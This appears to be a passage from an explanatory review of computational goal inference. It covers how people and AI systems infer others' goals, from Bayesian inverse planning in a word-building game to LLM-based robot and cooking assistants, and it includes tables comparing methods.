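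Counting every guess equally also distorts what people believed. Someone who is 90% sure of "take" and keeps "make" as a backup counts as evenly split between the two. Asking people to rate each guess would have avoided this but made the task slower.

Finally, all the evidence comes from one game, in which the models use only the layouts and the moves. People can use other cues. Zhang, Kemp and Lipovetzky (2024) found that people recognizing goals in Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, relied mostly on actions. But the timing of the actions and whether a goal was solvable sometimes influenced them too, especially when the actions were uninformative.

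### The remaining gap

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest three reasons why their best score, 0.35, falls short of the 0.44 between people:

- People's guesses in word games follow different statistics from ordinary text. The researchers suggest building the prior and the proposal from human guesses instead.
- People hold on to misleading early guesses longer than the model does with many particles, because the model proposes new words after every move. People may be more selective about when to look for new ideas.
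- People may forget earlier moves, which would make them less accurate but save effort.

The "drains" scenario fits the first explanation, since people there preferred short words that the models ranked low.

### Later studies

Siegel (2025) studied the question in cooking in *Computational Models of Goal Inference in Open-Ended Domains*, a Princeton senior thesis supervised by Tom Griffiths. In a task Siegel built called Recipe-Graph, people's predictions of a cook's goal correlated with those of Bayesian models. This supports the idea that people judge goals by how well they fit the evidence, but the correlation alone does not show how people come up with the goals.

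Shah, Saeed and colleagues (2026), in *A computational framework for understanding embodied plans*, had 60 people infer the goals and actions of someone building structures from blocks. Their model simulates the builder's body and the physics of the blocks, so it accounts for physical effort and gravity, which the Block Words models do not. It matched people better than simple heuristics or a standard robot planner did. But the researchers gave the model the final structures to evaluate as candidate goals, so it did not have to propose any itself.

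For *Goal Inference using Reward-Producing Programs in a Novel Physics Environment*, Davidson, Todd and colleagues collected 394 goals that people invented for a ball-launching game. One participant awarded 10 points for landing the ball in a bin and took away 5 for hitting a portal. The researchers' method did well above chance at identifying a player's goal from sample shots, but it chose from two to eight given goals. They left open-ended inference to future work. Goals like these are harder to propose than words because they combine conditions, bonuses and penalties, and no dictionary lists the combinations.

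## Using the method outside word puzzles

In Block Words, a letter model can propose goals because every goal is a word, and a planner can score them because the game has exact rules. In a kitchen, goals aren't words and there are no exact rules, so anyone using the method there must decide how to propose goals, how to score them, and how to describe the goals and the kitchen to a computer.

### What proposes the goals

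For everyday goals, the equivalent of the letter model would be statistics on which subgoals occur together, such as boiling water and fetching pasta. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggested distilling these statistics from large language models (LLMs), neural networks trained on large amounts of text to predict and generate language, in future work.

Most later systems skip the distilling and ask an LLM for goals directly. The system closest to open-ended SIPS is in Fu, Xu and colleagues' *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026), which does not cite the Block Words paper. A person steers a robot arm with a joystick, and the robot tries to infer the person's goal and help with the movement. Earlier systems of this kind usually chose the goal from a fixed list, but this one uses a particle filter in which an LLM keeps supplying new goals.

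The LLM receives a written description of the scene, along with the goals that the person has already completed or rejected. It proposes goals many times in parallel, each as an action and an object, such as "open" and "oven". The system groups proposals that mean the same thing and works through them until its estimate of coverage reaches 0.95:

coverage = 1 − (goals proposed exactly once) / (all proposals so far)

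If exactly one goal appears only once among 20 proposals, coverage is 0.95 and the system stops. It drops the goals that appeared only once and keeps the rest as particles, so a scene with many plausible goals gets more particles than one where the next step is obvious.

This formula estimates the chance that the LLM's next proposal will repeat an earlier one, which is different from the chance that the person's goal is on the list. An LLM that never proposes the right goal can still reach full coverage. As described, the rule could also stop very early, because two identical proposals at the start give a coverage of 1.

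Open-ended SIPS divides by Q when setting starting weights, so that a goal doesn't gain weight just because it is likely to be proposed. Fu and colleagues instead set a goal's starting weight to its share of the accepted proposals, so the prior depends on how often the LLM proposes each goal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a person is holding a sponge and the LLM proposes cleaning the plate 12 times, putting the sponge in the sink 6 times and wiping the oven twice. The joystick then moves in a way that is four times as probable under the sink goal as under either of the others.

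| Goal | Starting weight | After the movement | After the movement, with equal priors and division by Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean the plate | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.17 |
| Put the sponge in the sink | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Wipe the oven | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.17 |

Both results follow Bayes' rule, with different priors. If the system uses the frequencies, it doesn't have to compute Q, which is hard when an LLM can word the same goal in many ways. But it then has no separate prior to correct for goals the LLM mentions too often. Wiping the oven starts with one-sixth the weight of cleaning the plate, so the joystick input must favor it by more than six to one before the system rates it as more likely.

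The system updates the weights by working out how the robot would move for each goal and measuring how closely the joystick points the same way. Once a goal's weight passes 0.8, the robot contributes a tenth of the movement and the person the rest, so the person can always override the robot. An LLM writes the code for these movements and revises it using the person's corrections.

Twelve people compared the system with three alternatives: plain joystick control; SAPS, which blends the joystick with a pretrained robot policy and lets users state their goal aloud; and CASPER, which commits to one guess and then automates the task. Eleven people preferred the new system and one preferred the plain joystick. Success rates and completion times were similar to those with the plain joystick, but people spent less time steering.

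On tasks for which the robot had no ready-made skills, the new system reached 100% success by the third attempt, compared with about 67% for SAPS. Only the new system got three attempts, though, so some of the gain may come from people's practice. The study also did not test an otherwise identical system with a fixed list of goals, so it is unclear how much the open-ended proposals contributed.

### What scores them

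Open-ended SIPS scores a goal by running a planner, which needs the rules of the world and a lot of computation. A simple replacement is to ask an LLM how well each goal fits the observed actions.

GOOD, a method for inferring goals from conversation, has evaluated candidate goals in two ways. *Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) describes the earlier version, which prompted an LLM to role-play as a person with each candidate goal. It used the probability the LLM gave to the user's actual words as the likelihood in Bayes' rule. For example, "I'd like something sweet" is more probable from someone who wants cocoa than from someone who wants noodles.

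Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025) describe the later version in *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*. It asks an LLM which of two sets of goals is more likely and scores each set by its share of wins. They chose comparisons because earlier work had found LLMs more reliable at them. But a share of wins is not a probability. A set that beats three rivals and loses to one scores 0.75. If the LLM then adds four implausible rivals and the set beats them all, its score rises to 0.875, even though the user has said nothing new.

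*Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2026) describes BALI, a robot cooking assistant that infers a person's goal from actions as well as language. BALI has an LLM propose dishes and score how well each fits the person's actions and stated preferences. The robot plans a few steps ahead and asks a question when its uncertainty outweighs the penalty for interrupting. That penalty is high just after a question and then falls.

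The researchers simulated 967 cooking sessions with 30 recipes that the robot did not know in advance. An extra step is an action the recipe did not need.

| Method | Extra steps per session | Right dish ranked first | Right dish in top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GOOD | 13.4 | 56.7% | 89.8% |
| Actions only | 11.8 | 49.8% | 87.3% |
| BALI without questions | 4.9 | 57.5% | 98.1% |
| BALI with questions, small LLM | 4.1 | 75.2% | 98.8% |
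| BALI with questions, larger LLM | 3.1 | 78.9% | 98.9% |

When it asks no questions, BALI ranks the right dish first hardly more often than GOOD does. It wastes far fewer steps, probably in large part because it plans ahead, unlike GOOD. Most of BALI's gain in accuracy comes from asking roughly two questions per session.

Ghose and colleagues also report that, with questions, the last wrong guess came 6–7% of the way through a session. That is hard to reconcile with an accuracy of 75–79%, because a robot that guessed correctly from then on would be right at least 93% of the time.

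In both systems, an LLM's scores are only one part of the result. Gusmão, Oren and colleagues tested the scoring by itself in *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026). They gave each LLM a list of goals and some of an agent's actions, and asked it how probable each goal was. They compared the LLMs with a program that counts landmarks, which are actions that every plan for a goal must include. The table shows the results for Blocksworld, with about 20 goals per problem. An answer counts as correct if the true goal gets the highest score, including ties.

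| Method | Correct with 10% of actions | With 50% | With 100% | Goals tied for first with 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmark counting | 44.3% | 63.4% | 100% | 1.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 63.1% | 69.5% | 98.9% | 6.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 53.3% | 45.9% | 77.2% | 6.4 |
| GPT-4o | 43.5% | 33.3% | 41.3% | 5.3 |
| Qwen 3.5-9B | 0.4% | 1.6% | 22.8% | 0.0 |

GPT-OSS nearly matched the landmark program when it had all the actions. Much of its lead with only 10% of the actions came from naming many possible goals, 6.6 on average. GPT-4o did no better with all the actions than with 10% of them, and Qwen often gave no usable answer.

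So an LLM can score listed goals well without a planner, but success depends heavily on the model. Part of the difference may come from how much each model reasoned. The prompt asked for scores before any explanation, and GPT-OSS generated six to nine times as much text per problem as GPT-5.4 across the study's four kinds of problem. GPT-5.4 is also no longer among the newest models, so its results do not show the limit of what LLMs can do.

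Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *MindZero*, train a small model to produce both the goals and their probabilities. During training, the model sees an agent's actions and lists several possible goals, giving each a probability q. A planner, or a large LLM in the household tasks, then estimates how well each goal explains the actions. The model's reward is:

reward = Σ q × log(prior × likelihood) − Σ q × log q

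For a given list of goals, this reward is highest when the probabilities follow Bayes' rule. Suppose prior × likelihood is 0.04 for one goal and 0.01 for another. Probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 give a reward of −3.00, while giving the first goal a probability of 1 yields −3.22. Listing goals that explain the actions better also raises the reward, so training improves the proposals as well as the scores. Nobody has to label the agent's true goal, and the trained model runs without the planner.

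Zhang and colleagues measured how much a helper using these guesses sped up the work. In simulated household tasks, a trained model with 4 billion parameters gave a speedup of 19.1%. The same model gave 2.3% before training, while GPT-5.2 gave 9.4% and Gemini-3-Flash gave 17.7%. With 12 real people, the trained model gave 19.7% and Gemini-3-Flash gave 23.4%, but the difference was not statistically significant.

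In the simulation, restricting the model to a single goal cut the gain from 19.1% to 10.3%, which supports keeping several candidates. However, the household goals combine five types of task with a fixed list of objects and destinations, so the model has to find the right combination but never has to come up with a new kind of goal.

### How to describe the goals and the world

A planner needs a formal description of the world, which researchers usually write by hand. In *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025) have an LLM write it. Their system, LIRAS, turns written instructions into code for the objects, the rules, the agent's possible goals and what the agent can see, then scores the goals by inverse planning. Zhi-Xuan and Tenenbaum are co-authors. The scoring method extends SIPS, for which the team cites the 2020 and 2024 papers.

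In one maze, an agent walked towards a blue key. People who knew that each key opens one door thought it was probably heading for gem B. People who were told that keys were reusable judged gems A and B about equally likely, because the same key would open both doors on the way to A. LIRAS made the same adjustment, while the LLMs tested on their own still favoured B.

Ying and colleagues also tested a version in which the LLM wrote the description as before but drew the conclusions itself. In a task about a student choosing a food truck, the correlation with people's judgments of what the student wanted fell from 0.75 to 0.19. This is good evidence for using a planner with that LLM, Gemini 2.0 Flash, a light model. Without a planner, OpenAI's stronger o3 reached a correlation of only 0.45 on the food-truck task but slightly outperformed LIRAS in two-player mazes (0.81 to 0.78).

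LIRAS takes the possible goals from the instructions, so it does not need to propose any. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling, 2025) deals with a much larger set of goals by writing each one as a Python program. A robot sees one to three demonstrations of a task, such as putting utensils upright in a pot in order of size. The right program would find the utensils in any new scene, sort them and pass instructions to a planner. Zandonati et al. cite the Block Words paper as earlier work on inverse planning with simpler goals.

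A vision-language model, an LLM that also takes images, proposes the programs. A planner checks whether each program fits the demonstration and whether the person's approach was sensible compared with other ways of reaching the same goal. The model then uses the scores and the reasons for failure to revise its proposals. Zandonati and colleagues acknowledge that this loop lacks the principled reweighting of a true particle filter.

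A vague goal fits almost any demonstration, which is also a problem for programs, though not for single words. If someone sets a mug upright on a coaster, "put the mug down" and "put the mug on the coaster, keeping it upright" both fit. To tell such goals apart, the planner estimates what fraction of the ordinary ways of achieving the vaguer goal would also satisfy the stricter one. If only 5% of the ways to put the mug on the coaster keep it upright, an upright mug is 20 times as probable when the person intended it as when they only wanted the mug on the coaster.

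On a real robot arm, the method found the right program for three of four tasks from a single demonstration. The resulting plans succeeded in 42% of new scenes after one demonstration and 57% after three. Without the planner's scores, the success rate after three demonstrations was 10%, which is a large difference, though the test covered only four tasks.

### Helping someone whose goal is uncertain

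Goal inference is useful to an assistant even while the goal is still uncertain. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea in an assistant called CLIPS. CLIPS models a person as making a plan for both the person and the assistant, then saying part of it aloud, as in "Can you pass me the red key?" If there are three red keys, the person's movements help show which one they mean. An LLM estimates how probable the words are under each plan, and a planner handles the rest of the computation.

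CLIPS then chooses the action with the lowest expected cost across all the goals it considers possible. Suppose goal A has a probability of 0.6 and goal B has a probability of 0.4. Fetching a key that only helps with A has a cost of 2 if the goal is A and 10 if it is B, so the expected cost is 5.2. Unlocking a door that both goals require has a cost of 4 either way, so the assistant should unlock the door even though A is more likely.

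The assistant must also avoid treating its own behaviour as evidence of the person's goal. Otherwise, if it has stood still so far, it might conclude that the goal needs no help.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues found that CLIPS was more accurate and more helpful than GPT-4V, an LLM that accepts images. They argued that such models have all the information but fail to ground it in "a coherent theory-of-mind". Later results weaken this objection. Gemini-3-Flash helped real people about as much as MindZero did, and GPT-OSS scored complete action sequences almost perfectly. But GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Flash gave no speedup in MindZero's simpler grid world because their guesses kept changing. That comparison was somewhat uneven, since only MindZero's prompt included the fact that the person always fetches the nearer object first.

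### When the true goal is missing

CLIPS used a complete list of possible goals in its tests, either four gems or 6 to 12 household tasks. An assistant in a real home has no complete list, and applying Bayes' rule to an incomplete one does not show that any goals are missing.

Suppose someone takes out a bowl to feed the cat, but the assistant has considered only soup and salad. The person's actions have a probability of 0.02 if the goal is soup and 0.001 if it is salad. The probabilities of the listed goals must add up to 1, so soup gets 95%, however badly that goal explains the actions. The assistant starts heating soup, and its calculation of expected cost leaves out the possibility that the person is feeding the cat. Further actions may not correct the mistake, because the assistant uses them only to compare soup with salad.

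One remedy is to check whether any listed goal fits well enough. The earlier version of GOOD includes an "Unspecified Goal", for which the LLM role-plays as a person with no stated goal. If the user's words are more probable under the Unspecified Goal than under any listed goal, the system asks for new proposals. Fu and colleagues' robot arm has a similar safeguard. When the joystick points away from the movement for every listed goal, the robot stops helping, and the LLM takes the mismatch into account in its next proposals.

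These checks can still miss an unlisted goal that looks like a listed one. If the cat's bowl is next to the soup bowls, reaching for it looks much like making soup. Asking a question may not help either if the assistant chooses it to distinguish between the listed goals. "Tomato or chicken?" doesn't suit someone feeding a cat, although they can say they aren't making soup. If the assistant helps only weakly, as the robot arm does, the person can at least override a wrong guess easily.

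An assistant that correctly infers a user's goal still needs a basis for deciding whether to help, because the goal may harm someone else. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan and three co-authors argue that AI systems should follow standards that suit their social role and are negotiated by the people affected, rather than just one person's preferences.
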